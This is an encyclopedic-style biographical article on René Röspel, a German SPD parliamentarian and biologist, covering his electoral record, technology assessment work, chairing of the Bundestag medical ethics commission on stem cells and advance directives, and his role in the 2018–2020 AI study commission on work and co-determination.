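# René Röspel: a biologist in German research, bioethics and AI policy

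## Who is René Röspel, and what did he do in research policy?

René Röspel, born in Hagen on 9 July 1964, is a German biologist and politician who sat in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament, from 1998 to 2021. He belonged to the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) and served on the research committee throughout his time in parliament. He is notable mainly for two other posts. He chaired a parliamentary commission on medical ethics from 2003 to 2005, when German politicians were arguing over research on human embryos, and led the SPD members of a commission on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2020.

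### Training and constituency

Röspel holds a diploma in biology, the standard German university degree at the time and roughly equivalent to a master's. OpenSanctions, a database of public records on office-holders, combines Bundestag data listing him as "Dipl.-Biologe" with a Wikidata entry that dates his studies at Ruhr University Bochum to 1988–1993. The dates are less certain than the degree because volunteers edit Wikidata. Neither record shows when he joined the SPD or where he worked in the five years between the end of his studies and his election, so it is unclear whether he ever worked as a researcher.

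Röspel entered parliament in 1998, aged 34, by winning the constituency of Hagen with 55.9% of first votes. German voters cast a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second for a party list. He took over a safe seat that the SPD had held since 1961. In 2002 the constituency, which had covered only the city of Hagen, gained four neighbouring municipalities (Breckerfeld, Ennepetal, Gevelsberg and Schwelm) and was renamed Hagen – Ennepe-Ruhr-Kreis I. He won there that year with a similar share, 55.2%, and again in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017.

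The last of these wins, in 2017, was the narrowest. According to wahlergebnisse.nrw's *Endgültiges Ergebnis*, the official final result, Röspel received 58,206 first votes, or 39.2%, down from 47.1% four years earlier. The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) candidate received 44,948, or 30.3%. The two parties were almost level on second votes, with 43,548 for the SPD and 42,972 for the CDU, so Röspel ran nearly ten percentage points ahead of his own party. Some of that gap probably came from supporters of smaller parties who gave their first vote to a candidate with a chance of winning. But the CDU candidate received only about 2,000 more votes than her party, while Röspel received nearly 15,000 more than his, which suggests that some voters backed him personally. This remains uncertain because the totals do not show who split their votes.

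### Posts in research policy

Röspel sat on the Bundestag's Committee for Education, Research and Technology Assessment throughout his time in parliament, and also on the environment committee until 2005. The Bundestag does most of its detailed work in standing committees like these. Each has members from all the parties in parliament, roughly in proportion to their strength, who review the bills and reports in one policy field before the full chamber votes.

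A rapporteur handles a particular subject for a parliamentary group or committee, and Röspel was the SPD's rapporteur for health research. He was also the SPD's group spokesperson (Obmann) on the AI commission, which meant leading the party's members there and speaking for them. Within the SPD's parliamentary group, he was deputy spokesperson for research policy. He had that title by May 2013, when he commented on a cloning experiment in *Deutsche Stammzellforschung auch ohne Klonexperimente international gut aufgestellt* (2013), and still had it in October 2020, when he welcomed that year's Nobel prizes in *Nobelpreise in Deutschland würdigen die Bedeutung der Grundlagenforschung* (2020).

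The commissions on medical ethics and AI were temporary study commissions (Enquete-Kommissionen). Members of parliament and outside experts sit on these commissions with equal rights and write a final report with recommendations, which the Bundestag is free to ignore. Half of the AI commission's members were parliamentarians and half were outside experts, as Röspel noted in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018).

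After the 2013 federal election, the SPD negotiated a coalition with the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Röspel was in the SPD's delegation to the working group on education and research, which Johanna Wanka of the CDU and Doris Ahnen of the SPD led. Such groups draft the parts of a coalition agreement that guide ministries for the next four years, so a seat on one gives a member more influence than most committee work does. But the negotiators met in private, and Röspel's own contribution is unclear.

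He also sat on the governing and advisory bodies of several research organisations, most importantly the senate of the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large national research centres, from 2006 to 2021. He was a trustee of the Max Planck institutes for chemical energy conversion and molecular physiology, and from 2002 to 2007 he sat on the foundation board of CAESAR, a research centre in Bonn. Such positions let a member of parliament see closely how institutes spend public money, but they also bring him close to organisations whose funding his committee debates, which is relevant when reading his statements on research spending.

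### Technology assessment

Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society in order to advise parliament. The Bundestag's research committee is responsible for it, but an outside institute does the scientific work and runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) under a fixed-term contract. Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2022), a chapter of the parliament's handbook, traces the arrangement to 1990, when a department of the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe received the first contract. Parliament hoped that keeping the office outside its own administration would let it draw on existing expertise and lower the risk of party-political influence.

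A study begins when a parliamentary group or another committee proposes a topic. The rapporteurs for technology assessment, one from each party in the chamber, then prepare the research committee's decision on the work programme. They decide by consensus. The committee agrees a budget and a timetable with the head of the office, whose staff examine the technology's opportunities and risks, look at alternatives, and work out where parliament might need to act. Throughout, the rapporteurs check that the office's work keeps to its contract and is useful to parliament. The committee then reports the results to the Bundestag.

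Röspel was the SPD's rapporteur for technology assessment from about 2009. In December 2018, after he had spent nine years as a rapporteur and twenty as a committee member, an interviewer for TAB-Brief's *Berichterstattergruppe für TA* (2018) asked him where his lasting "great love" of the subject came from. He answered that the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) could spend a long time on questions that everyday parliamentary business left too little room for. He said its reports weighed opportunities against risks and, because they were public, also served debate outside parliament.

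The other rapporteurs in the same issue saw the work differently. Mario Brandenburg of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) thought the reports often overstated risks and suggested a name that referred to opportunities instead of consequences. Stephan Albani of the CDU complained of "German Angst" and promised to check the reports closely for neutrality. Michael Espendiller of the far-right Alternative for Germany wanted studies of unpopular subjects such as new types of nuclear reactor. Röspel asked, as he always had, for high scientific standards, independent experts and a broad range of topics. He was the most contented of the four, perhaps because he had helped to run the system for years, while the other three had all become rapporteurs that year.

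The only reform he suggested was for other committees and working groups to discuss the office's reports too. This was already happening to a fair degree. Figures from the Deutscher Bundestag show that the research committee took the lead on 26 of the office's reports between 1991 and 2009, far more than any other committee. From 2010 to 2016 it led on only 8, while the economic affairs committee led on 10.

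It is hard to say how much Röspel shaped the office's programme. Under the consensus rule, any rapporteur could hold up a proposal but none could push one through alone, so individual studies can't be attributed to one member. The rapporteurs' duties also included preparing the committee's decisions on how to organise technology assessment. In June 2018, for example, the committee voted unanimously to have the Karlsruhe institute continue running the office until August 2023, with two partners who contributed methods for identifying new technologies early and involving the public.

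His public support for the office is easier to document. In October 2010, while the SPD was in opposition, his name came first on a motion to mark the office's twentieth anniversary, ahead of Edelgard Bulmahn, a former federal research minister. The full title of the motion, Röspel, Burchardt and colleagues' *20 Jahre Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2010), describes the office as an international model for exchange between science and politics.

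Four years later he used one of the office's reports, on climate engineering, in a political argument. Climate engineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the earth. In a press release, *TAB-Bericht zu Climate Engineering untermauert SPD-Position* ("TAB report on climate engineering underpins SPD position"), Röspel (2014) declared that the SPD's parliamentary group rejected the use of climate engineering and that the report showed the risks and uncertainties to be far too great. Using expert advice this way is legitimate and common. But in his later interview he described the reports as helping members of parliament to make up their minds, whereas here the party had apparently already made up its mind and welcomed the support.

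### What he wanted from research funding

In his statements on the government's research programmes, Röspel repeatedly argued that public research money should pay for more than new technology. Röspel (2018), in *Hightech Strategie 2025*, supported the federal government's new innovation strategy because it covered social innovations as well as technical ones and brought different ministries together. A social innovation here is a new way of organising something, such as care for the elderly, and need not involve a new device. According to Röspel's *High-Tech- und Innovationsstrategie bringt Deutschland voran*, the coalition had promised in an earlier strategy to match research funding more closely to society's needs and to close the gap between basic research and its application.

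He applied the same idea to his own subject, health, when he discussed the government's framework programme for health research in November 2018. The programme covered basic research on widespread diseases, personalised medicine, treatments for rare diseases and stronger university hospitals. Röspel (2018), in *Gesundheitsforschung*, called these important priorities but added that medical innovations alone would not give patients better care. In his headline, he wrote that everything now depended on how the government filled in the details.

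Röspel largely trusted scientists to deal with the risks of dangerous research. Some life-science research can both protect and harm people. For example, a laboratory that studies how a virus spreads may learn things that would help someone build a weapon. Röspel (2016), in *Sensibilität bei sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung rückt in den Fokus*, named smallpox and influenza viruses as examples and said that researchers in these fields bore an especially high responsibility. He welcomed the scientific community's own efforts to address the problem. The obvious worry is that scientists who judge the risks of their own field have an interest in continuing the work.

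### The bioeconomy strategy of 2020

On 15 January 2020 the federal cabinet adopted a National Bioeconomy Strategy, and Röspel, the SPD's rapporteur on the subject, commented the same day. Röspel (2020), in *Nationale Bioökonomiestrategie*, defined a bioeconomy as an economic system that runs on renewable raw materials and uses plants, animals and microorganisms. He contrasted it with the present economy, which he said relies mostly on fossil raw materials and the exploitation of nature. The strategy was meant to move Germany towards a bioeconomy, and it covered areas handled by several ministries.

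Röspel approved of the strategy's general direction. The strategy listed fields in which the government would improve conditions for a bioeconomy, and it emphasized research funding. He thought both would bring a sustainable, circular economy much closer and help protect the climate and the environment.

Röspel complained that the text, which had arrived after a long delay, was still too imprecise. He saw this weakness in the instruments that cut across all the fields of action: cooperation between the federal government and the states, cooperation with other countries, and above all the participation of society. Participation, he wrote, must not be an "empty phrase". Civil society organisations had already criticised the government's dialogue with them as inadequate. Röspel agreed and asked the government to take up their criticism and involve them more. He also demanded that the ministries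 of agriculture and of research supply the missing detail quickly. He considered the Science Year 2020, a year of public events on the bioeconomy, a good start.

SPD ministers sat in the cabinet that had just adopted the strategy, so Röspel directed his criticism at the two ministries, which he pointedly described as led by the CDU. A member of a governing party can hardly reject a cabinet decision outright, but calling for more precision is a familiar way to express discontent with one.

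The objection may still have been sincere, since he had been asking for years that research policy serve society at large. But Röspel did not propose a procedure for giving environmental or farming groups a say, set the ministries a deadline, or explain what should happen if those groups and the researchers disagreed. Disagreement was likely, because a bioeconomy needs land and crops that people also want for food and nature conservation.

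## What did he do on medical ethics in parliament?

Röspel sat on both study commissions on medical ethics that the Bundestag ran between 2000 and 2005, first as a member and then as chair. He later led cross-party groups behind two bills on human embryos. The bill on imported stem cells became law in 2008, but the one on genetic testing failed in 2011.

### The first commission, 2000–2002

The Bundestag set up the commission "Law and Ethics of Modern Medicine" in March 2000 with the support of every parliamentary group. Its 13 members of parliament and 13 outside experts were to examine medical advances and do preparatory work for legislation. Margot von Renesse of the SPD chaired the commission. Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Recht und Ethik der modernen Medizin“* (2002) lists Röspel, then in his first term, apparently as a full member rather than a deputy.

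The commission's most urgent subject was embryonic stem cells. Biologists take these cells from an embryo a few days old, which destroys the embryo, and can then multiply them and turn them into almost any type of body cell. German law banned extracting the cells but not importing them. In July 2001 parliament asked the commission for advice on imports, and in November the commission presented two possible ways to regulate them, leaving the choice to parliament.

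In 2002 the Bundestag settled on a compromise, the Stem Cell Act, which banned imports in general but let researchers apply to bring in cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing) created before 1 January 2002. Because of the cut-off date, nobody abroad could win German customers by destroying more embryos. In a February 2008 interview, *Jetzt steht es 2:0 für die Politik*, Röspel recalled that he had voted against imports in principle and then supported the compromise.

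### The commission he chaired, 2003–2005

The first commission adopted its final report unanimously but ran out of time for several subjects, so the SPD, the CDU/CSU and the Greens proposed a successor. Deutscher Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommission Ethik und Recht der modernen Medizin* (2004) reprints their motion, which listed research on people who cannot consent, the distribution of scarce medical resources and organ transplants among the open questions. The three groups also argued that the first commission had helped parliament find widely accepted solutions to bioethical conflicts. The Bundestag agreed on 20 February 2003. The new commission's name put ethics before law, a change the parliament's press office pointed out in Deutscher Bundestag's *Neue Enquete-Kommission des Bundestages „Ethik und Recht der modernen Medizin“ konstituiert sich* (2003).

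Röspel became chair at the first meeting, on 5 May 2003. The rules for sharing out such positions gave the post to the SPD, so he owed it to his party's choice as well as to his own standing. Hubert Hüppe of the CDU was his deputy. The chair prepared, called and led the meetings, and took part in the debates. The commission again had 13 parliamentarians and 13 experts, who included doctors, lawyers, theologians, scientists, a psychologist and a nurse.

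In his preface to the 2004 brochure, Röspel called the first commission's subjects "as spectacular as they were speculative" and thought they directly affected only interested researchers and a small group of other people. This was a rather dismissive description of work he had taken part in himself. He wrote that the new commission was dealing with questions that affected every family, such as who decides when to switch off life support. He also warned readers not to expect agreement on everything, because some well-founded positions were incompatible and majorities would change from one subject to the next.

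The commission divided its work among five topic groups on the allocation of medical resources, the biosciences, research ethics, the end of life, and transplants. In March 2004, it merged the biosciences and research ethics groups. Röspel was a permanent member of the merged group and the allocation group. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission Ethik und Recht der modernen Medizin* (2005), the topic groups met 83 times and the full commission 42 times. The commission also held seven public and two closed hearings, four discussion events and an online conference.

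One hearing dealt with medical research on people who cannot give consent, such as young children and patients with dementia. Doctors need trials with these patients to develop suitable medicines for them, but the patients cannot judge the risks. The commission heard from people who run or regulate research, and later from people who had taken part in clinical trials, but it ran out of time to make recommendations on the subject.

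Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll 41. Sitzung* (2005) records that Röspel chaired the commission's citizens' forum in Tübingen on 4 July 2005. The forum discussed whether Germany should now sign the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, a treaty that sets minimum standards for medicine and research. The commission had already decided on 30 May to end its work with a progress report, so the forum could inform the public but was unlikely to lead to a recommendation.

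Its members were still divided two months later. Six of them, from the SPD, the CDU and the Greens or nominated by those parties, opposed ratification in a dissenting statement. They objected that the convention permits some research on people who cannot consent, even when the research benefits only others, and that it protects embryos less strictly than German law. Germany could have kept its stricter rules, but they feared that ratification would gradually weaken them. Ulrike Riedel, an expert nominated by the Greens, replied that only new legislation could weaken German law, and that the convention would raise standards in much of Europe. Röspel signed neither statement, and his view of the convention is unclear.

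### The dispute over advance directives

The commission's most contested proposal concerned advance directives, documents in which people state which medical treatment they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide. In September 2004 the commission recommended that the law recognise written directives but allow them to end life-sustaining treatment only if the patient had an irreversible illness that would lead to death despite treatment. Dementia or a persistent vegetative state alone would not be enough, even if the patient had explicitly refused treatment for that situation.

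The majority argued that a healthy person cannot foresee a future illness well enough to make a binding decision about it. It noted that seriously ill people often value their lives more than they had expected to. It also feared that old and sick people would come under pressure to sign. As further safeguards, the patient's representative would have to consult the doctor, a nurse or carer and, where possible, a relative before refusing life-sustaining treatment, and a court would have to approve the refusal.

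Several members disagreed:

- Michael Kauch of the FDP and others rejected the limit to fatal illnesses. They wanted a court to step in only when the doctor and the patient's representative disagreed.
- Marion Albers, a legal scholar whom the SPD had nominated, and others also rejected the limit. But they wanted stricter formal conditions, including medical advice before signing and regular updates.
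- Rainer Beckmann, a judge whom the CDU/CSU had nominated, opposed any law on directives because he did not think one could secure a dignified death.

The FDP warned in the 2004 brochure that the limit would allow forced treatment against a patient's declared will. The majority answered that an earlier wish is not the same as a present one, and that a joint discussion serves self-determination because someone has to work out how an old text applies to a new situation. That is a good argument for checking a directive carefully, but a weaker one for ignoring a directive that clearly covers the patient's condition, and dementia is among the conditions for which people are most likely to write one. In 2009 the Bundestag sided with Kauch on both points, passing a law under which directives apply whatever the type or stage of illness and a court decides only in cases of disagreement.

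### What the commission finished and left open

The commission completed two more interim reports. The March 2005 report on living organ donation responded to a severe shortage of organs. About 12,000 patients in Germany were waiting for one, with an average wait of around six years. Living donors already supplied almost one in five transplanted kidneys. The law allowed them to give such organs only to relatives and others close to them, and the commission's majority wanted to keep this rule.

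The commission opposed most exchanges between two couples in which each healthy partner donates an organ to the other couple's sick partner. The majority feared pressure on donors and hidden trade in organs. A minority replied that each donor is still acting to help their own partner. The commission also rejected anonymous living donation. Its third interim report, in June 2005, dealt with palliative medicine and hospices.

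The commission had planned to publish its final report in spring 2006, but the president dissolved the Bundestag in July 2005 and called an early election. On 6 September the commission adopted a status report instead. It had not reached an ethical judgement on euthanasia and assisted suicide, and it left long lists of questions on research ethics and the allocation of resources. It had not worked on the medical uses of nanobiotechnology or on the line between treating people and enhancing them. Röspel admitted in the preface that the full commission had neither debated nor voted on the material from the topic groups, and that the text was imprecise in places as a result.

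The FDP's members criticised him and the majority for producing more than 200 pages that nobody could examine properly in one meeting. They would have preferred a short summary and fewer but more concrete demands. The CDU/CSU members made a similar complaint about the chapter on allocation, which had reached them only in early August. They added that the original plans had not included a topic group on it.

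Röspel and Wolfgang Wodarg, the SPD's group spokesperson, answered in a dissenting statement of their own. They pointed out that the 2003 motion had named allocation as a subject and that the commission had set up the group that autumn, like the others. This showed that the subject had been planned from the start, but it did not rebut the complaint about time, which Röspel largely conceded in his preface.

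### Cloned embryos and promised cures

Shortly before the commission ended, the *Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst*, a magazine critical of genetic engineering, interviewed Röspel about a team led by the South Korean veterinarian Hwang Woo-suk. The team had reported obtaining stem cells from cloned human embryos. In this kind of cloning, researchers put the nucleus of a patient's body cell into an egg cell without a nucleus, let an embryo develop for a few days and remove its stem cells. Tissue grown from these cells should match the patient's genes, so the body would be less likely to reject it.

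In *Unverantwortliche Versprechen* ("Irresponsible promises", 2005), Röspel wrote that he had read the original papers and saw a clear technical improvement but no breakthrough. He compared it to making a car faster, which does not call for a different transport policy. He thought the ethical problem had not changed, because researchers still had to create embryos in order to destroy them for other people's purposes.

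He also doubted that the method could ever treat many patients. Hwang's team had reported using 242 eggs for its first cell line and about 17 for each later one. Röspel assumed that researchers could reduce this to 10 eggs per patient. At that rate, treating all of the roughly 750,000 people with Parkinson's disease in Germany would take 7.5 million eggs, and treating one per cent would take 75,000. He suggested that buyers would find cheaper eggs in Poland, and even cheaper ones in developing countries.

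The interviewer objected that stem cell researchers said 300 cell lines worldwide would cover their needs. Röspel replied that 300 lines could not match 10,000 different patients, so the main advantage of cloning would disappear. This was a strong point about treatment, but 300 lines might still have been enough for basic research.

Röspel called the promises of cures irresponsible towards the sick. In many cases of diabetes, for example, the immune system destroys the cells that produce insulin and would destroy their replacements too. He recalled that researchers had once promised a remedy for HIV within five years, and that 20 years had passed without a decisive breakthrough. This was a poor example, because drug combinations had made HIV treatable from the mid-1990s, though they did not cure it.

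He was not convinced by the economic hopes for embryonic stem cells either. He argued that Germany could not compete with the two billion that California was spending on them and should concentrate on adult stem cells, which doctors had used in bone marrow treatment for 40 years. He suspected that some people were talking down adult cells because embryonic ones offered quicker publications and patents.

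In January 2006 investigators at Seoul National University concluded that Hwang's team had fabricated data in both papers and had no stem cells from cloned embryos, although it had collected more than 2,000 eggs. The journal *Science* retracted the papers. Röspel had been right to distrust the promises and to worry about the supply of eggs, but he had accepted the data, as nearly everyone did at the time.

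### The 2008 law on imported stem cells

In the same interview, Röspel said he saw no reason to change the Stem Cell Act, because the cell lines researchers could already import would be enough for basic research for years. By February 2008 he was leading a cross-party group that wanted to move the Act's cut-off date for imported lines from 1 January 2002 to 1 May 2007.

When the magazine asked about this change of heart, Röspel denied that it was one. He said it had become clear in May 2007 that the older cells would soon be unfit for research. Mutations were building up in them, and scientists reported that results from different projects were becoming harder to compare. New evidence was a fair reason to change his mind, but his 2005 forecast had been wrong. The evidence also came from researchers, whose claims he had treated with much more suspicion three years earlier.

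His main argument was the political one that parliament's 2002 compromise, made to calm the dispute, could survive only if scientists had usable cells. He felt bound by that compromise. He still considered the destruction of embryos unjustifiable and thought that treatments for patients were a distant prospect. But since the new date would also lie in the past, nobody would have a reason to destroy more embryos for German research. He said politicians had now moved twice, the "2–0 for politics" in the interview's title, and it was the scientists' turn to show that the research was worthwhile.

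Moving the date raised two obvious objections. The first was that scientists could expect parliament to move it again, so it would no longer deter them. Röspel answered that about 500 cell lines now existed worldwide, so researchers could hardly claim a shortage in five years' time. The second objection was that scientists had recently turned ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic ones, which might make embryos unnecessary. Röspel found this very promising but noted that Shinya Yamanaka, one of the scientists responsible, still expected to need embryonic cells for a while.

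Several of his opponents had sat with him on the medical ethics commission. Hüppe, his former deputy, wanted to ban all imports because the research depended on killing embryos. Julia Klöckner of the CDU and others wanted to keep the old date and support research on adult cells. Ulrike Flach of the FDP wanted to abolish the date because it kept German researchers from using newer and better cells.

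On 11 April 2008 the Bundestag passed the bill from Röspel's group by 346 votes to 228, with 6 abstentions. The law also made clear that German scientists would not face punishment for work abroad with newer cells. Röspel had argued that the threat of prosecution unsettled researchers who wanted to join international projects, although he knew of no prosecutions. Parliament did not move the date again during his remaining 13 years there, which supports his claim that a single change would be enough.

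### Ethics advice after the commission

The 2005 report had left the next Bundestag to decide how to organise ethical advice. It mentioned several models, including the Office of Technology Assessment, in case there was no majority for a third commission. In his preface, Röspel praised the existing arrangement because it tied the debate to parliament while involving the public. He had also told the magazine in 2005 that such decisions belonged with the Bundestag, not voters or an expert body. He feared that promises of cures would decide any referendum, as he thought they had in Switzerland.

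Parliament instead created the German Ethics Council, an independent expert body that began work in 2008 and does not admit serving members of parliament. To keep a link with the council, the Bundestag set up a small ethics advisory board of its own members, which lasted until the 2009 election. It is unclear whether Röspel held an office on this board. Politicians and experts now sat on separate bodies, whereas on the commissions they had written and voted on reports together.

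### The 2011 vote on testing embryos

In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, doctors remove a few cells from an embryo created by artificial fertilisation, check them for a genetic disorder and transfer only unaffected embryos to the womb. In 2002 most members of the first medical ethics commission wanted to ban the test, while a minority thought it defensible in individual cases. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that existing law did not forbid it in cases of serious genetic risk, and parliament had to decide whether to change the law.

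Röspel and Priska Hinz of the Greens proposed a narrow exception to a general ban on testing embryos. Doctors could test only if the parents' genes made a miscarriage, a stillbirth or the child's death within its first year highly likely. They wanted to help couples who otherwise had little hope of a child who would survive, without letting anyone judge whether life with a disability was worth living. But the one-year limit was hard to defend to parents whose child was likely to die at two or three.

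Flach and the CDU's Peter Hintze wanted to also allow the test for any serious hereditary disease, after counselling and with an ethics committee's approval. They argued that it was better to test an embryo in the laboratory than to leave a woman facing an abortion later. Another group, including Katrin Göring-Eckardt of the Greens, wanted a complete ban because they feared that any exception would widen and that disabled people would come under pressure to justify their existence.

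The Bundestag voted on all three bills on 7 July 2011. Flach and Hintze's bill received 306 votes, the ban 228, and Röspel and Hinz's bill 58. Parliament then passed the Flach–Hintze bill by 326 votes to 260, with 8 abstentions. Röspel's compromise in 2008 had won a majority against both a ban and a more liberal law, but in 2011 most members preferred one of the clearer alternatives.

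## How did he come to AI policy, and what followed?

Röspel moved into AI policy in 2018, when he became spokesperson for the SPD's members on the Bundestag's new AI commission. By then he had sat on the research committee for twenty years and had chaired the medical ethics commission, so he knew the field and this kind of body. His reasons for taking the post are unclear, as he did not explain them in his press releases on AI or in a 2019 interview on the subject.

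### The appointment

The Bundestag set up the AI commission on 28 June 2018 at the joint request of the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the FDP and the Left Party. Sören Bartol, a deputy leader of the SPD's parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), described the party's aims the same day in the group's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018) ("Artificial intelligence is what we make of it"). He wanted Germany to lead the world in AI innovation while keeping to European values, and everyone to share in the wealth AI produced. He compared the rules AI needed to the traffic rules every driver has to follow.

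On 11 September Röspel and Bartol presented the SPD's four outside experts for the commission. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018), they were Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Lothar Schröder, a board member of the service-sector union ver.di; Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital network D21; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from D64, an association for digital policy. Bartol and Röspel admitted that Germany was starting late compared with other countries.

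The commission first met on 27 September. Daniela Kolbe, also of the SPD, chaired it. The commission divided most of its subjects among six project groups, and each party in parliament chaired one of them. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists Röspel as chair of the group on work, education and research. He was also a full member of the group on health, a subject he already handled for the SPD, and a deputy member of the group on the economy.

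### What he said about AI

At the first meeting, Röspel said that technology should benefit people and not the other way round. He promised a balanced debate that would cover AI's risks as well as its potential. He was more specific the following year, when Andreas Wille interviewed him for *Gesellschaftlich Aspekte von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2019) ("Social aspects of artificial intelligence").

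Röspel told Wille that AI would touch almost every part of everyday life, including care, health and education. Many people had great hopes for it, and many feared it would replace them. He thought politicians had to turn technological progress into social progress. His slogan for this, which he repeated in press releases until late 2020, was that the added value of AI must be social. The German word for added value, *Mehrwert*, is also Karl Marx's term for the surplus that employers gain from their workers' labour. Röspel put the word in quotation marks, perhaps to allude to Marx.

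He expected many occupations to disappear and new ones to emerge, and thought it naive to believe anyone could stop this. He therefore thought that employers should introduce AI in a way their staff could understand, involve them in the process and train them to work with it, and that the law should firmly protect employees' data. He argued that people who took part in the change would be less afraid of it and see its opportunities more clearly.

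Röspel argued that jobs would not simply vanish, citing a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would eliminate 75 million jobs within a few years and create 133 million. He added "allegedly", a sensible caution because the forecast rested on large companies' expectations. In December 2019 he used a more modest German government estimate of 1.8 million jobs lost and 2.3 million gained in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019).

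Both forecasts showed a net gain in jobs, but the first had almost 1.8 new jobs for each one lost and the second only about 1.3. A net gain also does little for a warehouse worker whose job disappears while a software company in another city is hiring. Röspel's answer to that problem was training, which he named as one of the SPD's three instruments, along with transparency and co-determination. Co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*) gives German employees the legal right to take part in certain company decisions, mostly through the works council they elect to represent them.

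He also worried about surveillance and the power of large companies. In the interview he pointed out that algorithms already monitored public spaces and influenced which news people saw, what prices they paid and whether they got a loan or insurance. Some people called this "digital dictatorship". He said Europe must not accept the formula that AI means big data, and big data means control and profit. He wanted democratic control of algorithmic decisions and laws against abuse and discrimination. He noted that even Mark Zuckerberg was now calling for regulation, and said Zuckerberg should be taken at his word.

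Röspel took the demand for democratic control almost word for word from Bartol's statement of June 2018, so it was the party's position as much as his own. Bartol had also asked for a supervisory authority, but Röspel left that out and did not say who should exercise the control or how.

In the interview, Röspel said that politicians must take people's fears seriously but also protect them from "utopias", a word he did not explain. He probably meant exaggerated hopes, since he had just mentioned hopes and fears together. But he may have meant far-fetched scenarios of any kind, because in 2020 he said one of the commission's purposes was to make the debate more factual.

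Röspel did not discuss advanced AI that people might be unable to control, either in the interview or in his press releases from 2018 to 2021. When he spoke of control, he meant companies and governments controlling people, or democracies controlling algorithms. Bartol had at least suggested that "groundbreaking breakthroughs" might come soon. Röspel called AI a worldwide paradigm shift at the commission's first meeting, but by October 2020 he was quoting the commission's report, which described AI as nothing more than "the next stage of digitalisation".

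### A quarrel halfway through

In December 2019, when the commission published interim results from three project groups, Röspel complained about some of its members. He wrote that the commission's task was to show that AI could offer more opportunities than risks, and that not everyone had understood this. He added that the subject was too important for "political games" and leaks, and that this had to change in the coming year. He named no one, and it is unclear which incidents he meant.

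His complaint about leaks was reasonable, since members of a commission need to be able to try out ideas in private. But his description of the task was odd, because a commission that sets out to show that the opportunities are greater has already answered one of its main questions. That description also conflicted with the balanced debate he had promised in 2018, and with his next few lines, where he wrote that the commission should identify scientific findings and derive recommendations from them.

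### The project group on work, education and research

Röspel's group began work in October 2019 and finished the following summer. Only three of its 13 full members were from the SPD's side (Röspel, Haddadin and Schröder), so the party needed others' support to get anything it wanted. The Bundestag published a summary of the group's provisional findings in September 2020.

The group found that only 6 per cent of German companies used AI in 2020 and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to, so there was little evidence of its effects on work. The group expected AI to take over some dangerous, heavy and repetitive tasks and to help people with complex ones. It also thought that helping employees could easily turn into restricting them. An assistance system that tells a worker what to do next may save effort, but it can also speed up the work, monitor performance more closely and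 make the worker's experience less valuable.

The group was more cautious about jobs than its chair had been. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, but the group doubted that this history was a reliable guide. AI might affect intellectual work that automation had not affected before, and the new jobs might not make up for the losses. Some people could lose their jobs while employers elsewhere were short of skilled staff.

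Röspel liked to compare AI to the steam engine. In 2019 he told Wille that the Industrial Revolution could supply "the right answers" for shaping AI. In later press releases, including the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020) ("Work with AI and despite AI"), he claimed only that that period could give "important pointers". The weaker claim fits his group's findings better. The Industrial Revolution is a good reminder that workers may need new rights when technology changes, but it can't show how many jobs AI will create.

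The group's main recommendations on work were:

- **Research:** The government should fund studies of AI's effects on employment and monitor individual industries together with unions, business associations and research institutes.
- **Co-determination:** Employees and their representatives should have a say when a company decides what an AI system is for and how to configure it, and again while the system is running and changing. They should also have a say on training and on how much work the system creates for people.
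- **Expert help:** Works councils should have easy access to outside specialists at the employer's or the state's expense. Independent certificates could help both sides to judge a system.
- **Hiring and personnel:** Humans should continue to make personnel decisions. Employers should tell people which data an AI system uses about them and why, and should not use data that people cannot consciously control. Involuntary facial expressions would presumably count.

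Involving employees repeatedly matters because a learning system can change after it is introduced. A works council may approve software that ranks job applicants fairly at first but later picks up a bias from new data. If the council has no say after the approval, it can do little about the bias.

The group wanted compulsory computer science in schools, lessons on AI across all subjects and compulsory digital training for future teachers. It also proposed a public online platform where adults could learn the basics of AI. It wanted social scientists to study how people used the systems that engineers built. The group ran out of time to consider the future of social insurance and suggested that another body take up the subject.

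The summary contains only the majority's position, because members were to submit their dissenting statements with the final report. It does mention one dispute, over whether to sort AI systems into levels by how much harm they could do. The government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed such a scale, and the majority thought companies could use a similar one if they weighed benefits too. Members disagreed about this in both the group and the full commission, but it is unclear which parties were on which side.

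### The final report

The commission published its final report on 28 October 2020. Its 19 members of parliament and 19 experts had held 94 meetings, including those of its project groups, and produced about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting statements and 6 replies to them attached. With that many objections, the report is better evidence of disagreement between the parties than of a consensus on AI.

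In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel listed four recommendations that he said the SPD had achieved. Two were for more research, one on the labour market and one on how people and machines work together. The others were for a public debate on the future of social insurance and for stronger co-determination. Only stronger co-determination would give employees new rights, and it was also the most likely to meet resistance from employers.

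The industry association Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a reference work that would remain useful. Bitkom was not impartial, since Susanne Dehmel, one of its senior managers, had sat on the commission and in Röspel's project group. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever* ("Not particularly clever"), argued that the commission had found no convincing answers on AI in journalism, a subject that belonged to a different project group from Röspel's.

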